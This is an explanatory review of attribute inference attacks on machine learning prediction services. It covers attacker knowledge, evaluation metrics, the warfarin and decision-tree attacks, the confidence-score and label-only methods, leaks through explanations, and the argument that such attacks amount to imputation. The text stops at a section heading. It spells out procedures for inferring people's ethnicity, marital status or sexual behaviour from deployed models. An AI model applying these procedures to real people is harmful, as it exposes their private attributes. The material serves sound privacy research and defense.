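# Attribute inference from machine learning APIs when the attacker knows little: what can be recovered, and how accurately

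## What attribute inference is and how its success is measured

Attribute inference uses a trained machine learning model, together with known facts about a person, to guess an unknown one. The unknown fact may be a diagnosis, an ethnicity, a marital status or the answer to an embarrassing survey question. The model usually serves an unrelated purpose, such as predicting income, but its developers trained it on records that included the unknown fact. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 using a model that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They combined its output with background facts about a patient to infer the patient's genetic markers. Companies now commonly open their models to outside users and charge by the query while keeping the training data private, as Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues describe in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022).

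### The record, the model and the attacker

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its discharge records to predict which surgical procedure a patient will undergo. It offers the model to other clinics through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send queries and receive answers. A clinic submits a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission and admitting diagnosis, and the model returns a procedure. An outsider with an account on the same service knows a good deal about one of the hospital's former patients, including the operation she had, but not her ethnicity. The outsider wants to use the API to infer it.

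Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, write such a record as z = (v, t, y), where v is the known attributes, t is the sensitive attribute the attacker wants to learn, and y is the label, the correct answer the model should predict. In the example, v is the patient's age, sex and admission details, t is her ethnicity, and y is the operation she had. The model takes v and t as input and predicts y, though its prediction may be wrong. The attacker knows v and usually y, but not t.

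Since t normally has only a few possible values, the attacker can complete the record with each value, send every version to the API and compare the outputs. An attribute with two values requires two queries per person.

How much the comparison can reveal depends on what the API returns. Some services return only a label, the most likely class, while others return confidence scores, the probability the model assigns to each class. If the hospital's model predicts a hip replacement for both versions of the record, a label-only service gives the attacker two identical answers, but a service with scores might return 0.81 for one version and 0.64 for the other. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define privacy attacks, gives some spam filters and auto-completion systems as examples of services that withhold the scores. Both kinds of service give the attacker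 black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see inside the model. An attacker with white-box access can also read the model's weights and internal activations, for instance because the developer shipped the model to users' devices.

Yeom and colleagues set up the attack as a game. An experimenter draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether the target comes from the training set or from the population at large. The attacker receives the partial record, access to the model, the size of the training set and knowledge of the population, and wins by naming t correctly. The coin flip lets the experimenter compare the attacker's success on members, whose records were in the training data, with success on non-members.

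Attribute inference differs from two related attacks in what the attacker wants to learn. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In the example, that would mean finding out whether the woman had been a patient at the hospital. In property inference, the attacker wants a statistic about the whole data set, such as the share of the hospital's patients who are Hispanic, and learns nothing directly about any individual patient.

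Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Many papers, including Mehnaz and colleagues', call attribute inference "model inversion", a name that other researchers reserve for reconstructing a typical input, such as a recognisable face, from a model. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses "attribute inference" for a different attack, in which the attacker uses an image model's internal representation of a photograph to predict a trait, such as race, that the model was never meant to report. That attack needs white-box access, and its results have little bearing on the hospital's API.

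### What the attacker knows beforehand

Auxiliary information is everything the attacker has apart from the model's answers. Papers differ greatly in how much of it they allow the attacker, so two attacks with similar scores may rely on very different assumptions.

Most studies assume that the attacker knows every attribute except the sensitive one, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes. For a census record, that means age, education, occupation, working hours, native country and whether the person has trouble walking, seeing or hearing. This is a lot to know about a stranger, so Mehnaz and colleagues also tested their attacks with some of these attributes missing. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) point out in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that one existing attack needs the known attributes of everyone in the target data set.

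An attacker who knows the target's true label, y, can check which version of the record leads the model to predict it. All the attacks that Mehnaz and colleagues compare, except plain guessing, require this label. Assuming that the attacker has it is sometimes hard to defend. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) observe that the warfarin dose is itself sensitive medical information, correlated with the genetic markers, so an attacker who already knows it is somewhat unrealistic. The hospital example has the same weakness, since many people would rather disclose their ethnicity than their operation.

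The *base rate* is the share of the population with the sensitive value. It is often the easiest item to obtain, because statistical offices publish such figures. The attack by Fredrikson and colleagues uses the base rates of all the attributes and a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label. The newer attacks by Mehnaz and colleagues and by Kabir and colleagues do not use base rates. Anyone who knows the base rate can also make the majority guess, which means always answering with the most common value, without querying the model.

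An *auxiliary data set* is a sample of complete records, including the sensitive attribute, from the same population as the training data or a similar one. In the example, it might be a file of discharge records from another hospital. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) vary the sample's size, from 50 to 50,000 records, and how closely it matches the training population. In some of their experiments the sample comes from all the hospitals in the data, and in others only from the seven largest or from a group of small ones. Liu and colleagues add a case more favorable to the attacker, in which the attacker holds part of the training data.

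Unlike the other items, an auxiliary data set shows how the sensitive attribute is related to the known ones, so an attacker who has one can predict t for a stranger without the API. This is called imputation, and it is the alternative explanation for much of what attribute inference appears to achieve.

The attacker also has to know which values t can take. This is rarely an obstacle, since a public query interface often shows all the values it accepts, as Kabir and colleagues note.

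### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is a poor measure of success when the sensitive value is rare, as sensitive values often are.

Suppose 600 of 10,000 people (6%) have the sensitive value. An attacker who answers "no" for everyone is right about 9,400 people, an accuracy of 94%, but finds none of the 600. A second attacker names 100 people as having the value and is right about 50. This attacker wrongly names 50 people and misses 550, so the accuracy is again 94%. However, half the names on the second attacker's list are correct, compared with about 6% if the names were chosen at random.

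Other measures distinguish the two attackers. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of the attacker's positive guesses that are right. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of people with the value whom the attacker correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the value who the attacker wrongly guesses have it.

| Attacker's answer | People named | Correctly named | Accuracy | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
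|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 94% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" for everyone | 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 names at random | 100 | about 6 | 93.1% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 names, half of them right | 100 | 50 | 94% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

The attacker who picks names at random and the one whose picks are right half the time differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy but by 44 points in precision.

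The example follows a design that Jayaraman and Evans used in 2022. They draw 10,000 candidates from the training data, score each by how likely the person is to have the sensitive value, and report the precision among the 100 highest-scoring candidates. In one of their data sets the base rate is about 6%. The design reflects the judgement that an attacker who can pick out some people with high confidence is dangerous to those people, even if the guesses about everyone else are poor.

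The problem also occurs with real data. In a survey data set that Mehnaz and colleagues use, about a fifth of respondents said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Guessing "no" for every respondent was 80.2% accurate, the highest accuracy of any attack in that comparison.

Precision ignores how many people the attacker finds, so an attacker who names one person and happens to be right scores 100%. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, therefore recommends reporting precision and recall together. He notes that several well-known privacy attacks succeeded with confidence on only a small fraction of their targets. One attack on Netflix users re-identified 2 of 50 people with high confidence, and an average over all 50 might well have made the data look safe.

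Precision also moves with the base rate. If b is the base rate, then

precision = (b × true-positive rate) / (b × true-positive rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate).

If the second attacker's rates stay at 8.3% and 0.5% and only the population changes, precision rises to about 86% at a base rate of 28% and falls to about 14% at a base rate of 1%. A precision of 50% is therefore a much stronger result when 6% of people have the value than when 28% do, and precision is hard to interpret without the base rate.

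For this reason some researchers prefer the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set a limit on false positives in advance, say 0.5% of the people without the value, and measure what share of the people with the value the attacker finds within that limit. Salem and colleagues trace the argument for this measure to work on membership inference, where an attack can be no better than chance on average and still succeed reliably against particular people.

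Several papers use single-number summaries instead, and the choice of summary can change which attacker scores higher. Mehnaz and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but warn that answering "yes" for everyone can raise it. They also report the G-mean and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the true-positive rate and the share of people without the value for whom the attacker correctly answers "no". The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth. An attacker who answers "no" for everyone scores zero on both. But the attacker with the list of 100 names gets a G-mean of only 0.29, while someone who flips a coin for each of the 10,000 people gets 0.50. The order reverses on the Matthews coefficient, with about 0.19 for the list and 0 for the coin. The G-mean is low for an attacker who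 names few people, even if those guesses are often right, because it depends heavily on the share of people found.

Another measure, advantage, comes from cryptography. Salem and colleagues define it as (P − G) / (1 − G), where P is the attacker's success rate and G is the success rate of someone without access to the model. Advantage has the same faults as the measure used for P. If P is accuracy and G is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, the attacker with the list has an advantage of zero.

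An attack can score highly even if the model gave nothing away. Francis gives the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy by always answering "male". If 98% of construction workers are men, the attack has revealed nothing about anyone in the data. The attacker's score therefore has to be compared with the score of a baseline guess, but researchers disagree about which guess to use.

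### The data sets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from four public datasets, whose "sensitive" attributes stand in for secrets that a real attacker would want.

| Data set | Records | What the model predicts | Usual sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | marital status (48% married) |
| General Social Survey | 51,020, of which 20,314 usable | how happy a person's marriage is | watched an X-rated film in the past year (20% yes) |
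| Census19 | 1,676,013 | whether a person earns over $90,000 a year | race (6% Asian) or marital status |
| Texas-100X | 925,128 | which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had | ethnicity (28% Hispanic) or sex |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census and is a standard test set in machine learning. The General Social Survey is a long-running American opinion survey. Jayaraman and Evans built the other two datasets for their 2022 paper because the existing ones were small or consisted of images. Census19 is an updated version of Adult, with 2019 records and an income threshold raised for inflation. Texas-100X contains patient records from 441 Texas hospitals and is the closest of the four to the hospital example.

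Researchers have to prepare these data carefully because other columns can reveal the target attribute. Adult has a "relationship" column with entries such as "husband" and "wife", which Mehnaz and colleagues deleted before they tried to infer marital status. Jayaraman and Evans likewise left race out of Texas-100X when the target was ethnicity.

Results on the same data set are not always comparable. Jayaraman and Evans keep all 100 procedures in Texas-100X as classes and try to identify Hispanic patients, who are a minority. Kabir and colleagues reduce the task to two classes, the ten most frequent procedures and the rest, and try to infer sex. They also select records from Census19 and Texas-100X so that the sensitive attribute splits evenly and has a chosen correlation with the label. They report accuracy, which is a fairer measure with an even split, where guessing the same value for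 every record is right only half the time, than in a population where 6% of people have the sensitive value.

### Three views of the evidence

Mehnaz and colleagues argue that prediction services leak their training data, because an attacker who queries the model recovers sensitive attributes better than one who guesses without it. Jayaraman and Evans respond that black-box attacks rarely find anything that imputation from the same auxiliary information could not. Kabir and colleagues consider the averages in both arguments misleading, because an attack that does poorly across a whole data set can do very well against a few groups, and an attacker can identify those groups.

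## The view that prediction services leak their training data

Researchers who regard prediction services as a leak argue that if a model uses a sensitive attribute, its predictions change with that attribute and so carry information about it. Anyone who can query the model can then try to infer the attribute from its predictions, without seeing the training data.

### Genetic markers from a drug dose

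Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference, and together with age and height they account for 54% of the variation in dose. An international consortium therefore collected patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and published a linear regression, which predicts the dose from a weighted sum of patient attributes.

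Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used such a formula to infer the genes from the dose. They fitted it to 2,644 of the consortium's patients and held back another 853. Their attacker knows the dose the patient eventually settled on, the base rate of every attribute and the size of the model's typical error. In one version the attacker also knows basic demographics such as age, race, height and weight, and in the other everything in the record except the genes.

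For VKORC1, which has three possible combinations of variants, the majority guess was right for 36% of patients and the attack for up to 58%. The researchers also trained a regression directly on the patients' genotypes, to see how well a linear method could predict them at best. It did only about five percentage points better than the attack. They therefore considered the published dosing formula nearly as useful to an attacker as the confidential records.

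The attack failed on CYP2C9. Guessing the most common genotype was right for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the regression trained on genotypes was more accurate.

The researchers also compared patients in the training data with patients they had held back. The attack on VKORC1 was three points more accurate for the training patients, and a similar difference persisted when they repeated the split 100 times. They took this as evidence that the model leaks information specifically about the people in its training data. But most of the attack's 22-point gain came from a relation between genes and dose that also held for patients the model had never seen.

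### Trying every value

The warfarin attack does not depend on the type of model, and most later attacks follow the same pattern. For an attacker who knows everything in the record except the sensitive attribute, it has four steps:

1. Complete the record with each possible value of the sensitive attribute.
2. Send each version to the API and note the model's answer.
3. For each answer, look up how often people who receive it have the target's true label.
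4. Multiply that figure by the base rate of the value, and choose the value with the highest result.

In symbols, the score of a value v is

score(v) = π(y, f(v)) × p(v),

where f(v) is the model's answer when the attacker fills in v, y is the true label, p(v) is the base rate of v, and π(y, f(v)) is the probability that the true label is y when the model answers f(v). For a model that predicts a number, such as a dose, π is larger the closer the prediction comes to the true figure. The attacker can often look these statistics up. In 2015 the prediction service BigML displayed them on the public pages of models that it otherwise kept closed.

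For example, suppose the attacker knows that a man in the Adult census data earns over $50,000 and wants to know whether he is married or single. The target model is a decision tree that Mehnaz and colleagues trained to predict income. It predicts a high income if the attacker enters "married" and a low one if the attacker enters "single". Of the people for whom this tree predicts a high income, 78% earn more than $50,000, compared with 12% of those for whom it predicts a low income.

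| Value tried | Model's answer | Share of people with this answer who earn over $50,000 | Base rate of the value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | over $50,000 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Single | $50,000 or less | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

The attacker guesses "married", which scores six times as high as "single".

If the tree had predicted a high income for both versions, the third column would be the same in both rows and only the base rates would differ. The attacker would then guess "single", the more common value, as they would have without the API. A rare value is also hard to detect. If only a fifth of people have it, the model's answers must favor it by more than four to one before the attacker will guess it.

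The method also extends to an attacker who is missing several attributes. The attacker tries every combination of the unknown values, multiplies the base rates within each combination, and adds up the scores of all combinations that share the same sensitive value. Multiplying the base rates treats the attributes as independent. Fredrikson and colleagues prove that the method makes the fewest expected errors under that assumption, which is the most neutral one for someone who knows only the base rates. They acknowledge that the method can perform poorly when attributes are strongly related, or when the model uses little of the information in the sensitive attribute.

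### Survey answers from decision trees

By 2015 several companies let customers upload a data set, train a model on it and offer predictions to others. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, tried the warfarin attack on two decision trees hosted by BigML. The trees had been trained on surveys that included questions about marital infidelity and watching pornography.

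The old attack did badly, wrongly concluding almost 60% of the time that a person in the training data had watched pornography. This figure is presumably the share of its "yes" guesses that were wrong, because when Mehnaz and colleagues later tested the same method on the General Social Survey, it guessed "yes" for only about 4% of those who had answered "no".

The researchers then designed an attack that requires white-box access. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions about their attributes, and each route through the questions ends in a prediction. BigML let owners publish the full tree, including the number of training records that followed each route. Suppose a respondent's known answers leave two possible routes, one for "yes" to the sensitive question and one for "no". If 40 training records followed the "yes" route and two followed the "no" route, an attacker who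 knows that the respondent is in the data can infer that "yes" is much more likely.

Against both trees, this attack produced no false positives (100% precision) among people known to be in the training data, but its precision was much lower for people outside the data. A relation that holds for the whole population would not produce this gap, so the gap is better evidence of a leak from the training data than the warfarin result. Even with perfect precision, the attack may have found few people. The attacker also has to obtain the counts and know that the target took part in the survey.

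A service that doesn't let users see its decision trees may still be exposed to some white-box attacks, because an attacker can sometimes copy a model by querying it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reproduced decision trees and other models almost perfectly by querying BigML and Amazon's service. But the 2015 attack also needs the number of training records on each path through the tree, and a copy that gives the same predictions does not necessarily include those counts.

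The 2015 paper also proposed a simple countermeasure: rounding the confidence scores. If a model returns 0.81 for one version of a record and 0.78 for the other, rounding both to 0.8 hides the difference. Fredrikson and colleagues reported that simple measures, including rounding and a change to how developers train decision trees, could drastically weaken their attacks with little loss of the model's usefulness. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt.

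### Attacks without base rates

Mehnaz and colleagues observed that the older black-box attack relies so heavily on base rates that it almost never guesses a rare value, and their two attacks don't use base rates. They expect the model's predictions to be correct more often, and to have higher confidence when correct, if the attacker enters the true value, because the model was trained on the record with that value.

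The confidence-score attack, which they call CSMIA, compares the model's answers with the true label. With two possible values there are three cases:

- The model predicts the true label for only one of the values. The attacker chooses that value.
- The model predicts the true label for both. The attacker chooses the value with the higher confidence score.
- The model predicts a wrong label for both. The attacker chooses the value with the lower confidence score, since the model is less sure of its mistake.

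The hospital example falls under the second case. The scores for the same operation were 0.81 and 0.64, so the attacker chooses the ethnicity that gave 0.81.

The label-only attack, LOMIA, works without confidence scores, so rounding them does not stop it. The attacker queries the model about many people, trying each possible value of the sensitive attribute, and keeps only the records for which exactly one value produces the true label. The attacker then trains a new classifier on these records to predict that value from the known attributes and the true label. This classifier predicts the sensitive attribute for everyone, including the people for whom the model's labels were uninformative.

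LOMIA in effect builds its own auxiliary data set from the model's answers. Mehnaz and colleagues consider this important because many earlier attacks, such as those on social media users, depended on finding people who had made the sensitive fact public. But the data LOMIA builds contain many errors. It collected 9,263 records from the Adult decision tree and marked 78% of them correctly, and it collected 2,387 from the tree trained on the General Social Survey and marked 65% correctly. The attacker also needs the true labels of many people, and in the experiments had them for the entire training set.

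Mehnaz and colleagues compared both attacks with the older one and with two guesses that ignore the model. The table gives the results against decision trees. The random guess assigns "yes" or "married" to half of the people.

| Target | Attack | Accuracy | Precision | True-positive rate | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched an X-rated film (20% yes) | Majority guess | 80.2% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
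| | Random guess | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| | Older black-box attack | 77.7% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 0.003 |
| | CSMIA | 61.3% | 25.4% | 49.4% | 0.11 |
| | LOMIA | 48.2% | 21.1% | 59.1% | 0.04 |
| Married (48%) | Majority guess | 52.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| | Random guess | 50% | 48% | 50% | 0 |
| | Older black-box attack | 61.3% | 88.1% | 22.4% | 0.30 |
| | CSMIA | 70.3% | 86.0% | 45.4% | 0.44 |
| | LOMIA | 70.1% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 0.44 |

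On the survey, the new attacks correctly identify far more people than the older one, but they are wrong about most of the people they name. CSMIA named 5,863 respondents and was right about 1,490, whereas picking the same number at random would have produced roughly 1,160 correct names. LOMIA was right about 1,782 of 8,435, against about 1,670 for random picks. When the target was a neural network trained on the same survey, Mehnaz and colleagues conceded that neither attack did significantly better than random guessing, though they argued that some groups of respondents might still be at risk.

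The older attack may look worse in this comparison than it should. Mehnaz and colleagues reverse the third step of the algorithm, defining it as how often the model gives each answer to people with the true label. Their survey tree predicts a "very happy" marriage for 84% of the people who called theirs "pretty happy", so for those people a wrong prediction gets more weight than a right one. But the attack would also have failed with the original formula, because with this tree's error rates and a base rate of 20%, it would have answered "no" for almost everyone.

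The results on Adult are much stronger, and Mehnaz and colleagues conclude that releasing a model trained on these data gives an attacker a significant advantage. Their detailed figures show that the advantage comes from the link between income and marriage. Of the 35,222 people in the training data, 8,773 earned over $50,000, and 86% of those were married. CSMIA guessed "married" for 8,678 of these high earners and for only 230 of the 26,449 people who earned less. Against a neural network, LOMIA's classifier relied on income alone, labeling every high earner married and everyone else single, which gave it a precision of 86% and a true-positive rate of 45%.

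The attacker made some 70,000 queries and learned that people with high incomes are usually married. This would help an attacker who did not already know it, and in that sense the attack beats guessing without the model. But income is the label, which the attacker already knew, and the attacker could have learned the same rule from any sample of census records. Jayaraman and Evans based their objection on comparisons of this kind.

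A smaller experiment is harder to explain in this way. Mehnaz and colleagues used a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight to train a decision tree that predicts how people like their steak, then tried to infer which of four age groups each of the 331 respondents belonged to. Always guessing the largest group was correct for 28% of respondents, compared with 47% for CSMIA and 40% for LOMIA. For 75 respondents, only one of the four age groups made the tree predict their actual steak preference, and LOMIA identified the age group correctly for 72 of them.

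Age is unlikely to reveal that much about taste in steak. The tree predicted the preferences of its own training respondents with 96% accuracy, while a neural network trained on the same data reached only 34%, so the tree had probably memorized many individual answers. That would be a true leak of training data. However, the survey was too small for the researchers to leave some respondents out of training and check whether the attack failed on them.

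### Does the attribute's importance predict the leak?

Mehnaz and colleagues warned that limiting an attribute's importance in a model may not be enough to protect it. If models leak an attribute because they use it, they should leak more when they rely on it more heavily, so the researchers checked whether this explained why the Adult models leaked far more than the survey models. They used BigML's measure of how much each attribute contributes to a tree's predictions. Marital status accounted for 9.6% in the Adult tree and the X-rated film question for 7.3% in the survey tree, a difference they judged too small to explain the gap in leakage.

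The researchers suggested that the base rates, 48% and 20%, were part of the explanation, and left other causes to future work. The breakdown by income points to another cause, the close relationship between the sensitive attribute and the label. Only 35% of the people with lower incomes were married, compared with 86% of the high earners, so an attacker can often guess marital status from the label alone. This also explains why the attacks worked better on high earners even though the tree predicted their incomes less accurately, a result that had puzzled the researchers.

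How important the sensitive attribute is to the model probably still matters when that importance is very low. Mehnaz and colleagues tested only data sets with few attributes, because they consider the attack unrealistic when there are many. A model with hundreds of inputs usually depends very little on any one of them, so changing the sensitive value would rarely change its prediction.

### Services that explain their answers

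Some services return an explanation with each prediction, usually scores showing how much each attribute pushed the model towards its answer. A bank might use these scores to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Explanations also give an attacker more information than a label and a confidence score alone.

Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, attacked these scores without trying every value. The attacker runs an auxiliary data set through the service, collects the explanations and trains a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from them. The attacker then chooses the cut-off for a positive guess that gives the best F1 score on the auxiliary data, and applies the classifier to explanations of other people's records.

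They tested four explanation methods on four data sets: Adult, COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida), a survey of law students, and credit card customers. The attacker tried to infer race and sex in two situations. In one, the model uses the sensitive attribute, and the attacker sees the explanation of a record somebody else submitted. In the other, the developer has left the attribute out of the model, and the attacker submits the rest of the record.

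The comparison results come from *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), a tool for checking whether fairness methods hide race and sex. Its attack also trains a classifier on an auxiliary data set, but uses only the model's predictions. The table gives the F1 scores, with the range across the four explanation methods.

| Data set and attribute | Attribute in the model: predictions | Attribute in the model: explanations | Attribute left out: predictions | Attribute left out: explanations |
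|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Adult, sex | 0.79 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63–0.65 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.89 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Law students, race | 0.97 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Law students, sex | 0.72 | 0.56–0.99 | 0.72 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Credit, race | 0.81 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 |
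| Credit, sex | 0.75 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations expose more than predictions do. This is clearly true for Adult and COMPAS when the model uses the attribute. When the developer leaves it out, explanations have a small advantage on Adult and essentially none elsewhere.

The results are strong because the service calculates the explanation from the value the attacker wants to infer. Integrated Gradients, one of the four methods, takes the difference between a person's value and the average value and multiplies it by the model's sensitivity to that attribute. If a data set codes men as 1 and women as 0 and two-thirds of the people are men, the difference is +0.33 for a man and −0.67 for a woman. The sign of the score therefore reveals the person's sex, as long as the model responds to sex in the same direction for everyone.

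This leak exposes the person whose record somebody submitted, whether or not that person was in the training data. Duddu and Boutet tested their attack only on people outside the training data. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (September 2026), a review of 25 studies by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, treats leaks about submitted records and leaks of training data as separate problems. It describes an attack on Google, Microsoft and IBM services in which the attacker uses their own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then reconstructs a customer's data from a leaked explanation report. Another team showed that the reconstruction can be perfect for a linear model with exact scores.

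The model cannot have memorized the attribute if the developer left it out. Duddu and Boutet say that other attributes then act as proxies, carrying information about race or sex indirectly. They also argue that the attacker could not have used these relations without the model, because race and sex have almost no correlation with the other attributes. But several attributes together could still predict race or sex well even if each one alone is almost uncorrelated with it, and the attacker already has an auxiliary data set from which to learn such a prediction.

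F1 scores make it harder to tell how much these attacks achieved. If 60% of people have the sensitive value, an attacker who guesses that everyone has it gets an F1 score of 0.75. The attacks that infer sex in the credit data score between 0.72 and 0.75, with precision close to 60%.

Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to compare such attacks with three alternatives: a guess from the base rate, a prediction from proxy attributes, and the same attack without the explanations. They define the leak caused by an explanation as the difference it makes to the attacker's success when the attacker's knowledge and number of queries stay the same. Duddu and Boutet made a version of the last comparison, using figures from the earlier paper. A proxy baseline for their experiment would impute race or sex from the auxiliary data.

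## The view that the attacks only fill in missing values

Jayaraman and Evans argue that if an attacker could predict the sensitive attribute equally well without the model, the success of an attribute inference attack is no evidence that the model revealed anything about the person. The link between income and marriage in the Adult data illustrates this objection. Jayaraman sums up the view in the title of a short notice about their work, *Attribute Inference attacks are really Imputation*.

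Survey researchers have studied imputation since the 1970s as a way to fill gaps in their data. Simple methods insert the average answer or copy the answer from a similar record, while better ones learn how the missing attribute depends on the others. If v is what the attacker knows about a person and t is a possible value of the sensitive attribute, imputation chooses

guess = the t that maximizes Pr(t | v),

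which is the most probable value given the known attributes. The attacker estimates these probabilities from an auxiliary data set.

Suppose the outsider who wants to know the former patient's ethnicity has discharge records from another hospital, and 70% of the women in them with a similar age, diagnosis and type of admission are Hispanic. The outsider can guess "Hispanic" without querying the API. If an attack using the API then gives the same answer, and the answer is right, that doesn't show that the hospital's model leaked any information.

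Researchers have since applied the argument to synthetic data, artificial records that organizations publish in place of real ones. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) treats these attacks as imputation and concludes that "every better imputer is a better attack". *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses imputation as a control. Its attacker has only the synthetic data, but the researchers also train a predictor on separate real records and look for leakage beyond what that predictor can infer.

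### Is learning about a population a privacy breach?

Even if an attack only exploits facts about a population, the attacker may have learned those facts from the model. Researchers disagree about whether this is a privacy problem.

Jayaraman and Evans cite a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference is "science" and not a privacy threat. The post is titled *Statistical inference considered harmful*. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) defend the same position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, using the example of smoking. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The studies established this before he was born and did not violate his privacy. They write that calling this a privacy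 violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

Bun and colleagues were responding to a paper that used census data to predict the ethnicity of voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The prediction for a voter can change if she moves across the country or changes her name. They therefore regard it as a statement about how names and places relate to ethnicity, not about her.

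In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2010) took the opposite position six years before McSherry's post. He used a definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which a published statistic discloses something if it lets anyone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. By this definition, a statistic can disclose something about people who contributed no data.

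Cormode showed that this happens in practice. He took counts from the Adult data and added random noise to satisfy differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's record barely affects what is published. He then used the noisy counts to build a simple classifier that predicts a person's occupation or marital status from a few other attributes. It was about as accurate for people he had left out of the counts as for those he had included. The classifier predicted marital status with more than 80% confidence for over 8,000 people, a quarter of the data. In some experiments, such confident predictions reached 85% accuracy.

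Cormode also considers a genetic study that costs millions of dollars. An attacker would never pay for such a study to learn one person's secret, but can build a classifier from its published results for free. The inference therefore results from the publication, even if the publication contains only facts about the population.

Both sides accept that such inferences are possible and that people cannot prevent them by keeping their own records out of the data. They disagree about whether to call them a breach of privacy. For Jayaraman and Evans, the answer depends on what is already public. Releasing the model adds no risk if an attacker can get the population's statistics elsewhere, but if those statistics are private, a model that reveals them can expose people to harm whether or not their records were in the training data. The remedy also differs, because a person can stop a leak of their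 own record by withholding it, but only the model's owner can limit what the model reveals about everyone.

### The test on census and hospital records

Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with black-box attacks on models trained on Census19 and Texas-100X. For each data set, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50,000 randomly chosen records. The census network predicted the income class correctly for 88% of its training records and 86% of the test records. The hospital network, which predicted one of 100 surgical procedures, was correct for 61% of its training records and 46% of the test records.

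Their attacker is well informed, with a large auxiliary data set from the same population as the training data. They imputed the sensitive attribute with another neural network and compared it with four attacks:

- The attack by Yeom and colleagues completes the record with each possible value and runs a membership inference test on every version. Among the versions that appear to come from the training data, it chooses the one whose sensitive value has the highest base rate.
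- CAI, a simplification by Jayaraman and Evans, chooses the value for which the model has the most confidence in the true label.
- WCAI, a weighted version of CAI, multiplies that confidence by the imputation probability, Pr(t | v), and chooses the value with the highest result.
- CSMIA is the confidence-score attack by Mehnaz and colleagues.

The table shows the accuracy of each method, averaged over five trials.

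| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| CAI | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| WCAI | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |

Except on gender in Census19, the majority guess does at least as well as CAI, CSMIA and the attack by Yeom and colleagues, though CAI ties it on gender in the hospital data. Only WCAI beats the majority guess in every column. Jayaraman and Evans attribute this mainly to imputation, since WCAI without the imputation probability is CAI, which does far worse on race and ethnicity.

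They also describe WCAI's accuracy as similar to that of imputation, but it is higher in all four columns, by one to five percentage points. The standard deviation between trials was less than one point, so the model seems to have helped a little.

Bayes' rule suggests another source for this advantage. If y is the true label, then

Pr(t | v, y) is proportional to Pr(t | v) × Pr(y | v, t).

Imputation provides Pr(t | v). The model's confidence in the true label when the attacker enters t estimates Pr(y | v, t). WCAI multiplies the two, so it approximates imputation from both the known attributes and the true label. Jayaraman and Evans define imputation as using only the known attributes. An attacker whose auxiliary data set includes the label could impute from both without querying the model, and might do as well as WCAI.

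### Why gender in the census data is an exception

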